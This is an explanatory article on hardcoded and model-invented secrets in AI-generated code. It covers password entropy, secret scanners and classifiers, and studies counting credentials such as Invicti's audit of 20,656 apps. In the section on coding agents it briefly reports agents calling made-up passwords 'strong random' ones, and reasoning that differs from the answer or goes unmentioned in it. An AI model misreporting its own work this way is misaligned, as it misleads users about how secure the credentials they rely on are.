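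An earlier test of 11 models, including GPT-5.2, had a similar outcome. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) requested numbers from 15 distributions, with 1,000 separate calls for each. Ten of the models failed on all 15. These results don't measure passwords from newer models, but a model that can't pick a number evenly is unlikely to pick 16 characters evenly.

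Made-up API keys can have the same weakness as made-up passwords. They can contain the repeating loops mentioned earlier, and Zhao and colleagues discarded such strings when they searched models' output for memorised keys.

### Agents that could have run a generator

A coding agent is a model that can edit files and run commands on the developer's computer, so it can generate a secure random string with a command such as `openssl rand`. Irregular tested several popular agents and found that they often made up the password themselves instead. It reports examples and tendencies without counts, so its results don't show how often this happens.

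OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex at its highest reasoning setting, sometimes ran a secure generator. On other attempts it wrote the password directly and described it in its reasoning as a "strong random password". In one run with the previous model, the password in the reasoning differed from the one in the answer, which suggests that the model had simply written a second one. Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.5 usually wrote passwords itself. In one case, it reasoned that the request was too simple to need any tools, but didn't mention this in its answer.

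When Irregular used the request "Please generate a password", Claude Code with Opus 4.6 usually ran `openssl rand` or something similar, and so did Google's Gemini CLI. When Irregular changed "generate" to "suggest", both agents wrote the password themselves. Perhaps "suggest" sounds like a request for an idea and "generate" like a job for a program, but the tests don't show whether that is the reason.

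In real projects, a developer may ask an agent to set up a database without mentioning a password, so the agent fills one in. When asked to "set up a secure MariaDB server", some agents often generated the password securely. When asked for a MariaDB server without the word "secure", and then for a root user (an account with full control of the database), the same agents could use a password that the model had made up. People who think less about security are therefore more likely to get the weaker password.

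Irregular also shows files that the agents wrote. One sets a database's root password to `Rt7xK9mP2vNqL4wB`, which closely resembles the one in the shop's file. Another is a small web service that checks visitors' requests against an API key. It reads the key from an environment variable, but if nobody sets one, it uses this value from the code:

`sk-metrics-4f8a9c2e1b7d3f6a0e5c8b9d`

The last 24 characters use only the digits and the letters a to f, as random keys often do, but they alternate strictly between digit and letter. A fair generator would produce this pattern, starting with a digit, only about once in 36 million keys. An attacker who knows the pattern has at most 71 bits left to guess instead of 96. That would still be far too many possibilities to try, but the passwords above suggest that the characters aren't random within the pattern either. Anyone who has the code can also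 read the key, however random it is.

The same behaviour also occurred outside programming. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent, made up a password when it registered an account on the forum Hacker News.

Running code to generate a password helps only if the code calls the right kind of generator. Trail of Bits' *Provisioning cloud infrastructure the wrong way, but faster* (2024) describes scripts in which ChatGPT and Claude created account passwords with Python's `random` module, which is meant for simulations and games and isn't safe for secrets. Gu and colleagues had a related problem when they let Gemini models run Python. The code called an ordinary generator without giving it a starting value, and the test environment apparently fixed that value, so separate runs returned the same numbers. Gemini 3.0 Pro followed an instruction to use the current time as the starting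 value, which solved the problem for their experiment. This would be a bad way to create a password, because someone who knows roughly when the script ran can try the possible times.

A prompt can also remove the need for an agent to supply any secret. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, had the two agents build web applications in 12 sessions. Their prompts told the agents to read the signing secret from an environment variable and to make the program exit immediately if that variable was unset. Code scanners found no hardcoded secrets in the code from any session. These prompts were much more detailed than a one-line request for a server, so the study doesn't contradict Irregular's examples.

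### Model-written passwords on GitHub

If a model's passwords follow recognisable patterns, people can search for them in published code. Irregular searched GitHub for fragments such as `K7#mP9`, a common opening in passwords from Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, and found dozens of matches, including in test code and setup instructions. GitGuardian then searched more systematically, using classifiers built from 8,000 passwords, 200 from each of 40 models by 11 providers.

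The classifiers are Markov chains, a much older and simpler way of predicting text. A chain gives a password s of m characters the probability

P(s) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × p(s₃ | s₂) × … × p(sₘ | sₘ₋₁)

This resembles the language model's formula, except that each character depends only on the one before it. GitGuardian built separate chains for individual models and providers, and one for all the passwords together. A password that gets a high probability from the Claude chain and low ones from the others probably came from Claude. On new model-written passwords, the chains identified the right model 55% of the time and the right provider 65%. Many of the errors were mix-ups between similar models, since several providers' passwords share sequences such as `#kL9`.

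GitGuardian applied the chains to 34 million passwords that had appeared on GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026. Its rule required more than 75% confidence from both a model's chain and a provider's chain, and a good enough match with the general chain. About 28,000 passwords (0.08%) met the rule.

The accuracy figures of 55% and 65% measure how well the chains distinguish one model's passwords from another's. The GitHub search had to distinguish models' passwords from everybody else's, so those figures don't show how reliable this count is. GitGuardian gives no false-alarm rate for that task. A rule that wrongly flagged one in every 1,200 ordinary passwords would produce about 28,000 hits even if models had written none of them. The strong fingerprints make it unlikely that all the hits are false, but the total could be far from the true number.

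The count also omits some model-written passwords. GitGuardian excluded models from xAI because they often write passwords such as `P@ssw0rdS3cur3!2023`, which look like weak passwords from people. A chain trained on those would have flagged many passwords that people chose. Other models sometimes write similar passwords. An agent that Irregular tested gave a database the password `P0stgr3s!S3cur3#2024`. A search for random-looking patterns would probably miss that password, as well as common defaults such as `supersecretkey`.

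Some of the hits were clearly in places where they mattered. At least 1,800 .env files contained a value that the chains attributed to a model, including encryption keys and passwords for outside services. GitGuardian also found such passwords in the connection details of web and database services. It reasons that a person must have asked an AI for these passwords and chosen to use them, unless a coding agent had set up the services. Other passwords were in commits made by an AI agent. Of the 8,700 commits with a password attributed to Anthropic's models, 41 named Claude as co-author. That label is optional and missing from much of the code that Claude writes, so if the attributions are right, Claude helped write at least 41 of these commits.

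GitGuardian concludes that the problem is real but not widespread. It adds that some of the passwords came from the providers' leading models, not just old or cheap ones.

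## Telling a placeholder from a working secret

A reviewer who finds `supersecretkey` or `kT9vQ2mZx7LpR4wN` in a program has to decide what to do about it, and a large project contains too many such strings to research each one. It makes sense to start by checking the string's format, comparing it with lists of known examples and calculating its entropy, because reading the surrounding code, asking the issuer and getting a person's judgement take more effort. Secret scanners automate most of these steps, but their makers mainly want to find live secrets, not to determine whether a program is safe to put online.

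### Formats and known examples

Many services give their keys a recognisable form. AWS key IDs often start with `AKIA`, and Stripe's secret keys start with `sk_live_` or `sk_test_`. GitHub's *Clearer names for secret scanning detector types* (2026) calls these "provider secrets". It uses "generic secrets" for passwords, private keys and other credentials that aren't tied to one service. Scanners find provider secrets with regular expressions, patterns that describe the characters a key may contain. These patterns would find the AWS key ID in the shop's file as well as a real payment key, but they would skip `supersecretkey`, which has no special format.

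Patterns can also miss a key because of the character next to it. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) placed generated keys in different kinds of code. The open-source scanner Gitleaks found an AWS key ID in an ordinary assignment but missed one passed directly to a function, because its rule accepts only a few characters after the key, such as a quotation mark or a space, and not a closing bracket. Gitleaks had this problem with six of the nine kinds of key it could detect. TruffleHog reported an AWS key ID only when the matching secret was in the same file.

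False alarms are just as common. Mishra's own scanner reported ten secrets in 292,527 lines from four open-source projects, and all ten were false alarms. Six came from a template for a database address, with the words "username" and "password" where the real values belong, and the scanner rated them critical. This scanner gave the most false alarms of the three on Mishra's constructed test strings, but the fewest on the real projects. A low error rate on one collection of code is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on another.

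A list of known examples removes some of these false alarms. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched AI agents' add-on packages for credentials and discarded matches that appeared in comments or documentation or resembled `your-api-key-here`. A similar list would remove YOUR_API_KEY and the AWS pair from the shop's results.

But matches on a list like this shouldn't all be treated the same way. A matching value is probably harmless if an outside service checks it, as AWS does with its sample key. If the program checks the value itself, as with `supersecretkey` or the machine keys on Microsoft's list, attackers probably have it too.

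### What a scanner's entropy score measures

The entropy in the previous section described a process that produces passwords. A scanner sees only one string, so it calculates a different quantity from the characters in that string:

h = −(f₁ log₂ f₁ + f₂ log₂ f₂ + … + fₙ log₂ fₙ)

Here f₁ to fₙ are the fractions of the string that each distinct character accounts for. In `supersecretkey`, four of the 14 characters are e, two are s, two are r, and six others appear once each. This gives about 2.95 bits per character.

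A scanner that dismissed everything below 3.5 bits, Biringa and Kul's cutoff for classing a short secret as a password, would miss `supersecretkey` and the administrator's password, the two values that could give strangers access to the shop. It would still flag both halves of the AWS sample, which don't give access to anything. The sample secret scores 4.66 bits, the highest in the shop's files.

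The database password scores 4.00, the maximum for 16 characters, because no character appears twice. The password that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in 18 of 50 conversations also scores 4.00, because the calculation doesn't take other conversations into account. A properly random password of that length would usually repeat a character and so score slightly less.

Some scanners don't calculate the score for strings like these. The entropy check in Mishra's scanner covers only quoted strings of at least 20 characters. The shop's signing secret and database password are too short, and neither is in quotation marks.

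### The code around the value

A variable name such as `JWT_SECRET` identifies a credential that has no recognisable format. The code that uses the variable then shows whether the program or an outside service will check the value. Checking that code is the most useful step for someone deciding whether to deploy the shop, because it separates `supersecretkey`, which the program will accept as a working secret, from `YOUR_API_KEY`, which an outside service will reject.

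Automated tools often run narrower checks. Chen and colleagues wanted to find leaks, so their program looked for credentials that reached functions that send data over the network or write to logs or files. A function that only signs a token does none of these things.

The file's location is another clue, since a password in a test may only ever reach a mock. According to GitHub's *Copilot secret scanning for generic passwords is generally available* (2024), its password detector skipped files in common programming languages if their path contained "test", "mock" or "spec". This avoids many false alarms, but Help Net Security's *Using AI to reduce false positives in secrets scanners* warns that such filters also discard real secrets. If the model had saved the shop's start-up script as `tests/seed.py`, that rule would have skipped the administrator's password, even though the shop creates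 the account when it starts.

Comments can mislead in a similar way. *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation* (2024) describes generated programs in which the model hardcoded a password and added a comment advising against doing so. The program still runs with that password until someone replaces it.

### Asking the issuer

Testing a key with the service that issued it shows whether the key works. *How we accelerated Secret Protection engineering with Copilot* explains that GitHub does this by sending the key to an unobtrusive part of the provider's API. The test would show that the AWS sample key does not work and that a real payment key does.

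A key that a service accepts isn't always dangerous. Stripe accepts its own sample test key, and GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* estimates that about 10% of valid secrets have little impact, for example because they give access only to a test environment. The larger problem is that many credentials, such as `supersecretkey`, have no issuer that a scanner could check them with.

GitGuardian reports that companies that fix only confirmed secrets miss 46% of the critical ones. Its website says these missed secrets "lack validation checkers", meaning that its tools could not test them, rather than that they failed a test. The figure comes from open incidents at GitGuardian's customers, and "critical" means a score of at least 85 out of 100 on the company's own risk scale. GitGuardian has an interest in the result because it sells secret scanning, including detectors for these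 untestable secrets.

Its other figures show why companies rely on the check anyway. GitGuardian rates 17,000 of the 1.3 million secrets it can't validate as critical. Someone reading them in random order would go through about 76, on average, to find a critical one.

### What people find and what they disagree about

A person can notice credentials that every tool misses. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (Gorijala, 2026) compared nine scanners on 194 credentials in code that one organisation's websites sent to visitors' browsers. Twenty-seven of the credentials turned up only when an analyst read the code. The 194 include only credentials that the analyst or Claude Opus 4.7 found, so both may have missed others.

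Manual review also removes false alarms. After automated analysis and test runs, Chen and colleagues had 1,427 suspicious packages left, and three reviewers confirmed leaks in 520 of them.

Reviewers still need to agree on what counts as a secret. For example, Stripe's publishable test keys start with `pk_test_` and may appear in a web page. A widely used collection of secrets labels one as sensitive, but *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (Rahman, Wahab and colleagues, 2025) treats such keys as harmless.

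The steps give these results for the shop, again with a real payment key for comparison:

| Value | Fixed format? | On lists of examples? | Entropy score | Does an issuer accept it? | What the owner should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOUR_API_KEY | No | Yes | 3.25 | No | Supply a real key, or payments fail |
| AWS sample ID | Yes | Yes | 3.68 | No | Supply a real pair, or photo uploads fail |
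| AWS sample secret | No fixed prefix | Yes | 4.66 | No | Same as for the ID |
| `supersecretkey` | No | Probably | 2.95 | No issuer to ask | Replace it before launch |
| Administrator's password, "password" | No | Yes | 2.75 | No issuer to ask | Replace it before launch |
| Database password | No | No | 4.00 | No issuer to ask | Replace it before launch |
| A real payment key | Yes | No | Usually high | Yes | Cancel it if others could read the file, and store a new one elsewhere |

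### One set of files, six credentials or none

A code analyser that reports every value where a credential belongs would count six in the shop's files. Such a tool may even flag `your_username`. A scanner that reports only keys that their issuers accept would count none. The owner could not learn from either count that three values need replacing before launch and that two features need real keys.

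Published counts of credentials may mix working secrets with values that are only labelled placeholders. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) found 82 plaintext credentials in generated code, a total that covers usernames, passwords and API keys. Many of the programs hardcoded the key Flask uses to sign session cookies, which is a working secret once the site is online.

Companies that make scanners generally try to filter out dummy values. GitLab's *GA Release* describes an AI filter for "test credentials, example values, and dummy secrets", which GitLab classes as false positives. GitGuardian says future versions of its filter will address "dummy" passwords, and gives the example of a database login for "john doe" with the password `john_doe_pwd`. That login may well be a dummy, but the password works if the program also creates the database account with it.

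GitGuardian says it accepts a small risk that its current filter, the False-Positive Remover, will discard ambiguous cases, including some test and dummy credentials, so that customers can trust the remaining alerts. In the company's internal tests, the filter's precision was about 99% or more. Precision is the share of reported strings that really are secrets, so it doesn't measure how many working defaults the filter has discarded. GitGuardian also applied the filter to its public GitHub data back to 2021, so its yearly totals of leaked secrets probably leave out some values like `supersecretkey`.

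### A classifier in real conversations

A classifier can be almost perfect in a test and still give many false alarms in use. In *WildCode Revisited*, Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025) used regular expressions to search for secrets in real ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, and found key-like strings in 1,380 of them. Many of these strings were placeholders that ChatGPT had inserted for the user to fill in, so the researchers trained a classifier to remove them.

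The researchers trained the classifier on 100,000 strings generated from rules. Half imitated real keys, and the other half were placeholders such as `API_KEY`, `insert_your_key` and "password". The classifier relied most on how many digits a string contained and on its entropy. On 15,000 further strings made by the same rules, it correctly identified 99.76% of the placeholders and 99.65% of the imitation keys.

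In the real conversations, the classifier left 209 of the 1,380. The researchers read these and found actual API secrets in 111, or 53%.

Part of the explanation is the base rate, meaning how common real secrets were to begin with. They made up half of the test set but only about 8% of the conversations. If π is the share of items with a real secret, t the fraction of those that the classifier lets through, and f the fraction of the other items that it wrongly lets through, then

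share of real secrets in the results = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

When π is small, even a low f can add many false alarms. But the base rate accounts for little of the gap here. Assuming that the classifier removed no real secrets, 1,269 conversations contained none. At the test's error rate of 0.24%, about three of these would have passed. In fact 98 did, an error rate of 7.7%. The table separates the two effects:

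| Items and error rate | Without a real secret | Wrongly let through | Real secrets let through | Share of results that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set at 0.24% | 7,500 | 18 | 7,474 | 99.8% |
| Test set at 7.7% | 7,500 | 579 | 7,474 | 93% |
| Conversations at 0.24% | 1,269 | 3 | 111 | 97% |
| Conversations at 7.7% (the actual result) | 1,269 | 98 | 111 | 53% |

Rare secrets alone would have lowered the share to 97%, and the higher error rate alone would have lowered it to 93%. Together they lowered it to 53%. The classifier had more chances to make a mistake in conversations with several strings, but each conversation would have needed about 33 placeholders to explain the higher error rate. More likely, real conversations contained kinds of strings that the researchers' rules never produced. Random-looking keys made up by ChatGPT could be one example, though the paper doesn't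 describe the 98 false alarms.

The paper also reports no check of the 1,171 conversations that the classifier removed. The classifier's training data listed "password" as a fake, so it probably also removed working defaults. The count of 111 conversations therefore covers key-like API secrets, not every value that would let somebody in.

Users had supplied the secrets in 84 of the 111 conversations. These came to only 34 different keys, because some people pasted the same key repeatedly. Some of the keys still worked. Khanmohammadi and colleagues counted a secret as user-provided if the similarity score between ChatGPT's output and the user's text was above 0.5. They don't say what the other 27 conversations contained. ChatGPT may have reproduced some of those keys from its training data, but the comparison may also have missed keys that users had typed, so the 27 conversations aren't evidence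 of 27 memorised secrets.

### Language models as detectors

A language model can read the code around a string as well as the string itself. GitHub's *Finding leaked passwords with AI* gives this as the reason for using one to detect passwords, which regular expressions handle badly. Rahman and colleagues tested the idea on strings that 761 regular expressions had found in 818 GitHub projects. A model received each string with 200 characters of surrounding code and classified it as "Secret" or "Non-sensitive".

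The best result came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, after extra training on 24,000 labelled examples. It found 1,463 of 1,500 secrets and wrongly flagged 4 of 1,500 other strings. Of the strings GPT-4o flagged without extra training, 82% were secrets when its prompt contained no examples and 93% when it contained several.

Half of the test strings were secrets, compared with 15,084 of the 97,479 strings in the full collection. If secrets were as rare in the test as in the full collection, and the error rates stayed the same, GPT-4o's 82% would fall to about 46% and its 93% to about 72%. The specially trained model would stay above 98%. However, its training and test strings came from the same collection, so it could do worse on other code, as the classifier in *WildCode Revisited* did.

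Models newer than GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 also disagree about some strings. In Gorijala's study, GPT-5.5 confirmed 207 of the 247 candidates that Claude Opus 4.7 had identified as secrets. GitHub has also replaced its detection model and reports that the new one raised "weighted acceptance" by 11.5%, but that figure doesn't measure how the model treats working defaults.

Rahman and colleagues gave their trained model a function that compares a visitor's login with the username `user123` and the password "password", and prints "Login successful" if they match. The model classified the credentials as non-sensitive, which they count as correct because the credentials lack the complexity of real secrets. They also count it as correct that the model flagged a Stripe key starting with `sk_test_`, which can't take a real payment. A more capable model trained on the same labels would learn to make the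 same choices. For a model to learn to flag the login, the labels would have to record whether the program accepts the value.

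## How often they appear in code generated on request

Invicti searched 20,656 generated web applications for the working default `supersecretkey` and found it in 1,182 of them, or 5.7%. Other researchers have counted hardcoded credentials in single functions and short programs. Their results for language models range from 0.4% to 27.8%, but each percentage has a different denominator.

### One string in 20,656 applications

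For its November 2025 audit, Invicti asked many models for "production-ready" web applications and did not edit the code they produced. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max, and smaller ones such as GPT-5 mini.

Models tend to return the same few applications unless the prompts differ a lot. Bogdan Calin, who ran the audit, describes a workaround in Invicti's podcast episode *20,000 Apps Under the Sea* (2025). Calin had several models list themes, technologies and requirements, such as a type of database or a system of user roles. Combining entries from these lists produced many different prompts, and Calin also varied the temperature. Generating all the applications took about two days.

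The 5.7% is the share of applications that contain one particular string. Other hardcoded secrets don't count towards the 1,182, including `supersecretjwt`, the signing secret in the restaurant-ordering application that Invicti broke into, and any random-looking password that a model made up. The share of applications with any hardcoded credential is therefore probably much higher. Invicti says that many of the applications hardcode signing secrets, API keys or database passwords, but doesn't give a total.

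Invicti counted `supersecretkey` wherever it appeared, which could include a test or a sample file that the running program never reads, so strangers couldn't necessarily get into all of the 5.7% of applications that contained it. Some of the prompts asked for static sites, which don't normally have logins and so don't need a signing secret. Among applications that do need one, the string must be more common than 5.7%.

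How often a string appears in the collection also depends on what share of the applications each model wrote. If one model writes `supersecretkey` in 10% of its applications and another in 1%, the combined rate is 5.5% when each writes half of the collection and 9.1% when the first writes nine tenths of it. Invicti has published all the applications on Hugging Face, so other researchers can separate the results by model or search for other strings.

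### Recurring secrets and logins

Several models used `supersecretkey`, but each also repeated its own secrets across applications. GPT-5's most common one was `supersecretjwt`. Claude Sonnet often wrote `your-secret-key-change-it-in-production`, even though the prompts asked for production-ready applications. The wording marks this string as a placeholder, but a server will still use it to sign tokens.

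Calin noticed that newer models sometimes include the application's name or type in the secret, as in `cooking-site-key-change-in-production`. A fixed list of known secrets would miss this one, but someone who knows the pattern and can see that the site is about cooking could still guess it.

The same logins also recurred, commonly admin@example.com with "password" and user@example.com with "password" or "password123". Invicti says these may be worse than the signing secrets, since an attacker only has to type them into the login page.

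Using a known signing secret takes one more step, because the attacker first has to forge an administrator's token. When a model writes the same secret in hundreds of applications, an attacker can use one short list against all of them instead of starting again with each site. If `supersecretkey` were the signing secret in all 1,182 applications, a single guess would give an attacker access to about one in 17 of the applications in Invicti's collection. That is a min-entropy of about 4 bits, on the measure used earlier for model-written passwords.

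The applications also share features that help an attacker automate the work. Many use `/api/login` for logins and `/api/register` for new accounts, with the same names for the form fields. The shared addresses let a program register on an unfamiliar site, collect a token and test it against a list of secrets, though the addresses aren't flaws in themselves. Invicti's website scanner now does this, with a list that held tens of thousands of secrets before Calin added the ones from the generated applications. An ordinary computer can try a list of that size against one token in well under a second.

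Calin's explanation is that AI companies start with much the same internet text and then add their own material. That would explain both the strings that several models share and those typical of a single model, but the audit didn't test it.

Other flaws also recur across models. For *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026), Kahn and Hastings gave ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini identical requests for three office scripts: one to collect product prices from websites, one to email a list of people and one to sort files into folders. Claude Code reviewed the nine scripts and grouped its findings into 17 kinds of flaw. Nine of the 17 appeared in code from all three assistants.

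The review prompt allowed at most five findings per script, and all nine scripts reached that limit, giving 45 findings. The totals therefore can't show whether one assistant was safer than the others.

Hardcoded credentials are not among the 17 kinds. Only the email script needed a password, and the prompt included an instruction to read it from a .env file. The detailed prompts in Ong and Vikati's study, described earlier, had a similar effect. Invicti's results might have been quite different if its prompts had specified where to get the secrets.

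### What else the audit found

Invicti added these checks to a scanner it sells and advertises them in its article, so it has an interest in making recurring secrets seem important. Others can easily check the count of 1,182 because the applications are public. Invicti's broader conclusions depend more on Calin's judgement, since the full manual reviews covered only a few dozen applications.

Calin also ran several code analysers on the whole collection. They produced thousands of alerts, many of them duplicates, and Calin estimates that only about 20 were real. In the other cases, the tools had analysed the code incorrectly or had reported a flaw that nobody could exploit in the running application. This is a reason for caution about the studies below, which rely mainly on such tools.

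Calin saw far fewer traditional flaws than expected, such as SQL injection, in which text typed by a visitor runs as a database command. Three years earlier, Invicti had studied GitHub Copilot and found that it often suggested code without regard for security. Neither the article nor the podcast gives counts of these flaws, so the improvement is Calin's impression as an experienced reviewer.

In a later study, *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) concluded instead that newer models produce about as many weaknesses as older ones, and sometimes more. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the methods. They chose programming tasks that invite particular weaknesses, and counted whatever an analyser detected without checking whether an attacker could use it. The two studies differ less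 on SQL injection, which made up only 7.2% of the weaknesses the later study found in Python and 3.1% of those in JavaScript.

### Hardcoded credentials as a share of all weaknesses

Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues gave five models ten unfinished web programs to complete. Each program was built around one weakness, and one of the ten was about hardcoded credentials. The models were GPT-4.1, GPT-5, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. Each model completed every program ten times in each of four languages, for a total of 2,000 samples. These samples are the baseline for the paper's main subject, reducing such weaknesses.

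| Language | Hardcoded credentials (CWE-798) as a share of all weaknesses found | Samples with at least one weakness of any kind, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 7.2% | 52–81% |
| JavaScript | 17.7% | 83–90% |
| Go | 18.5% | 40–59% |
| Java | 27.8% | 70–87% |

The middle column shows hardcoded credentials as a share of all weaknesses counted in each language, so the 27.8% for Java doesn't mean that 27.8% of the Java programs contained a hardcoded credential. For each language, the researchers combined the results of all five models and counted each kind of weakness once for every scenario in which it occurred.

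Hardcoded credentials can make up a larger share of weaknesses simply because other weaknesses are rarer. Their share was 7.2% in Python and 18.5% in Go. With invented counts, ten hardcoded credentials would be 7.2% of 139 weaknesses and 18.5% of 54. Go had the fewest samples with any weakness, so its higher share may not mean that models hardcode credentials more often in Go than in Python.

The counts also include labelled placeholders such as "your_username". The paper's printed examples include a Python program by GPT-4.1 that connects to a database as "root" with the password "yourpassword", and a JavaScript program by the same model that uses "your_mysql_password". A Java program by o4-mini has the user "dbuser" and the password "dbpassword", below a comment with an instruction to adjust the settings.

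If the database already exists, a labelled placeholder only makes the connection fail. The paper doesn't separate labelled placeholders from values that would let a program run. It notes that models often hardcoded credentials in code that connects to a database, so placeholders could make up a large part of the total.

To check the study's detection of weaknesses, the first author read all the samples, and two outside reviewers examined 96 samples from the wider study. Their agreement scores with the first author were 0.94 and 0.78. The researchers also compared the main analyser, CodeQL, with a second one, Semgrep. On average, about two thirds (0.67) of the weaknesses reported by either tool were reported by both. These checks cover weaknesses in general, so they don't show how reliable the figures for hardcoded credentials are.

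### The same functions written by people and by models

People also hardcode credentials, so counts for models are more informative when compared with counts for people who did the same work. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) made this comparison with 507,044 functions from public GitHub projects, 285,249 in Python and 221,795 in Java. Three models each wrote their own version of every function from the short description that accompanied it, and Semgrep then searched all four sets for weaknesses.

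The Java results include three categories that matter here: hardcoded credentials, hardcoded cryptographic keys, and debugging code that somebody left active.

| Author of the 221,795 Java functions | Hardcoded credentials (CWE-798) | Per 1,000 functions | Hardcoded cryptographic keys (CWE-321) | Active debug code (CWE-489) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 784 | 3.5 | 541 | 1,948 |
| ChatGPT | 1,737 | 7.8 | 989 | 5,659 |
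| DeepSeek-Coder | 5,199 | 23.4 | 1,757 | 17,533 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 901 | 4.1 | 367 | 4,680 |

DeepSeek-Coder's functions had more than six times as many hardcoded credentials as functions written by people, while Qwen2.5-Coder's had 15% more. Qwen2.5-Coder wrote fewer hardcoded cryptographic keys than people did. The counts therefore depended more on which model wrote the code than on whether a model or a person wrote it. These are counts of findings, and one function can have several. In Python, hardcoded credentials were not among the ten most common weaknesses that the paper reports.

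The models wrote much shorter functions than people did, so the difference is larger per line of code. In a successor study, discussed below, the average Java function was 14.1 lines long when written by people and 6.8 when written by Qwen2.5-Coder. Qwen2.5-Coder's code therefore had about 2.4 times as many hardcoded credentials per line as human code.

The models may also have been at a disadvantage because they had less context than the human programmers. Somebody who writes a function as part of a project can read the password from the project's settings. The models were given only a description and sometimes the function's opening line, which didn't show whether any settings existed. The human code also came from popular projects, where other people may already have found and removed some of the credentials. The comparison shows what these models write with little context, which isn't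 necessarily what they would add to an existing project.

The models were already old when the paper appeared in August 2025. GPT-3.5 generated the ChatGPT functions in April 2023, and the other two were open models well behind current systems.

The successor study, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026), adds 280,518 C functions, bringing the total to 787,562. The Java figures are unchanged. Hardcoded credentials are not among the ten most common weaknesses in C either. Most of the findings in C concern how programs handle memory.

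Improta and colleagues also gave 1,000 of the Python tasks and 1,000 of the Java tasks to gpt-oss-20B, a newer open model from OpenAI. It produced less vulnerable code than GPT-3.5 in both languages.

The paper also tested Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, on 600 tasks chosen because the older models had done badly on them. Semgrep found at least one security weakness in 30.2% of Opus 4.8's functions and 22.7% of those written by people. In Java, the figures were 16.0% and 12.5%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Most of the extra weaknesses were of kinds other than hardcoded credentials, such as letting a visitor's text run as a system command. The paper gives no separate figure for hardcoded credentials, so it doesn't show whether Opus 4.8 writes fewer of them than the older models did.

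### Debug mode and other leftovers

Generated code can contain settings left over from documentation examples as well as secrets, and in one study a debug setting was more than three times as common as hardcoded credentials. *Security of LLM-generated Code* gave 81 short Python tasks to seven tools, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Amazon's CodeWhisperer, and collected 567 programs. The largest category, with 381 findings, was the exposure of sensitive information. Flask's debug mode accounted for 69% of these, or about 263, compared with 82 hardcoded credentials in the same programs.

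Flask's debug mode, which developers switch on with a setting such as `debug=True`, restarts the program whenever the code changes and shows detailed errors in the browser. The error page has a console that can run Python code on the server. This is useful on a developer's own computer, but on a public website it could give a stranger control of the server. The console asks for a PIN, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

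As with `supersecretkey`, a program with this setting works normally, so the owner may never notice it. But the setting doesn't always take effect. Many Flask programs turn on debug mode in a block that runs only when the file is started directly, and production servers usually load the program another way and skip that block. The study's count doesn't distinguish programs where the setting would take effect in production from those where it wouldn't.

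None of CodeWhisperer's 81 programs switched on debug mode, and none contained a hardcoded credential. The other six tools each produced between 6 and 24 hardcoded credentials, with Gemini producing the most. The study suggests that Amazon probably designed CodeWhisperer to avoid debug mode. If so, a tool's makers can keep a common leftover development setting out of generated code even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

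The Java functions described above had a similar problem. DeepSeek-Coder's functions had nine times as many findings of active debug code as functions written by people, and the other two models' functions had two to three times as many. Some of this code prints the details of an error, including the chain of function calls that led to it. Developers need that information while testing a program, but it can help an attacker if the program shows it to visitors.

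There is less evidence on other kinds of residue. Invicti's list of recurring logins shows that example.com addresses are common in generated applications, and Kahn and Hastings include fixed file paths among their 17 kinds of flaw. These studies don't separately count sample domains, outdated identifiers or the names of storage buckets (containers for files in cloud storage).

### Why the rates can't be averaged

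The table puts the main results side by side.

| Study | Models | What the prompt asked for | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invicti | Many, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A whole production-ready web application | Applications containing `supersecretkey` | 1,182 of 20,656 (5.7%) |
| Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues | GPT-4.1, GPT-5, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek R1 32B | The missing part of a short web program | Hardcoded credentials as a share of all weaknesses | 7.2% in Python to 27.8% in Java |
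| Cotroneo and colleagues | GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder | One function that matches a description | Hardcoded credentials in 221,795 Java functions | 901 to 5,199 for models, 784 for people |
| Improta and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | One function, from a set of difficult tasks | Functions with any security weakness | 30.2% for the model, 22.7% for people |
| *Security of LLM-generated Code* | Seven tools, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 | A short Python program | Hardcoded credentials and debug mode in 567 programs | 82 and about 263 findings |
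| Kahn and Hastings | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini | An office script, with any password in a .env file | Up to five flaws in each of nine scripts | No hardcoded credentials listed |

An average of these results would have no meaning, because an application, a function and a weakness are different units. A low rate per function can go with a high rate per application. If each function has a probability r of containing a hardcoded credential, and the functions are independent, then the probability that a project of n functions contains at least one is

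1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If 0.4% of functions contained a hardcoded credential, which is close to Qwen2.5-Coder's rate, a project of 200 independent functions would have a 55% chance of containing at least one. Functions in real projects aren't independent, since a project usually needs passwords in only a few places. The calculation is therefore not an estimate for real projects, but it shows how much the rate depends on whether it is measured per function or per project.

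The tasks also differ in how often they require a credential. Most web applications with user accounts need several, while a function that sorts a list needs none. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, 7 of the 81 tasks were designed to provoke hardcoded credentials, and the total depends on which tasks were selected.

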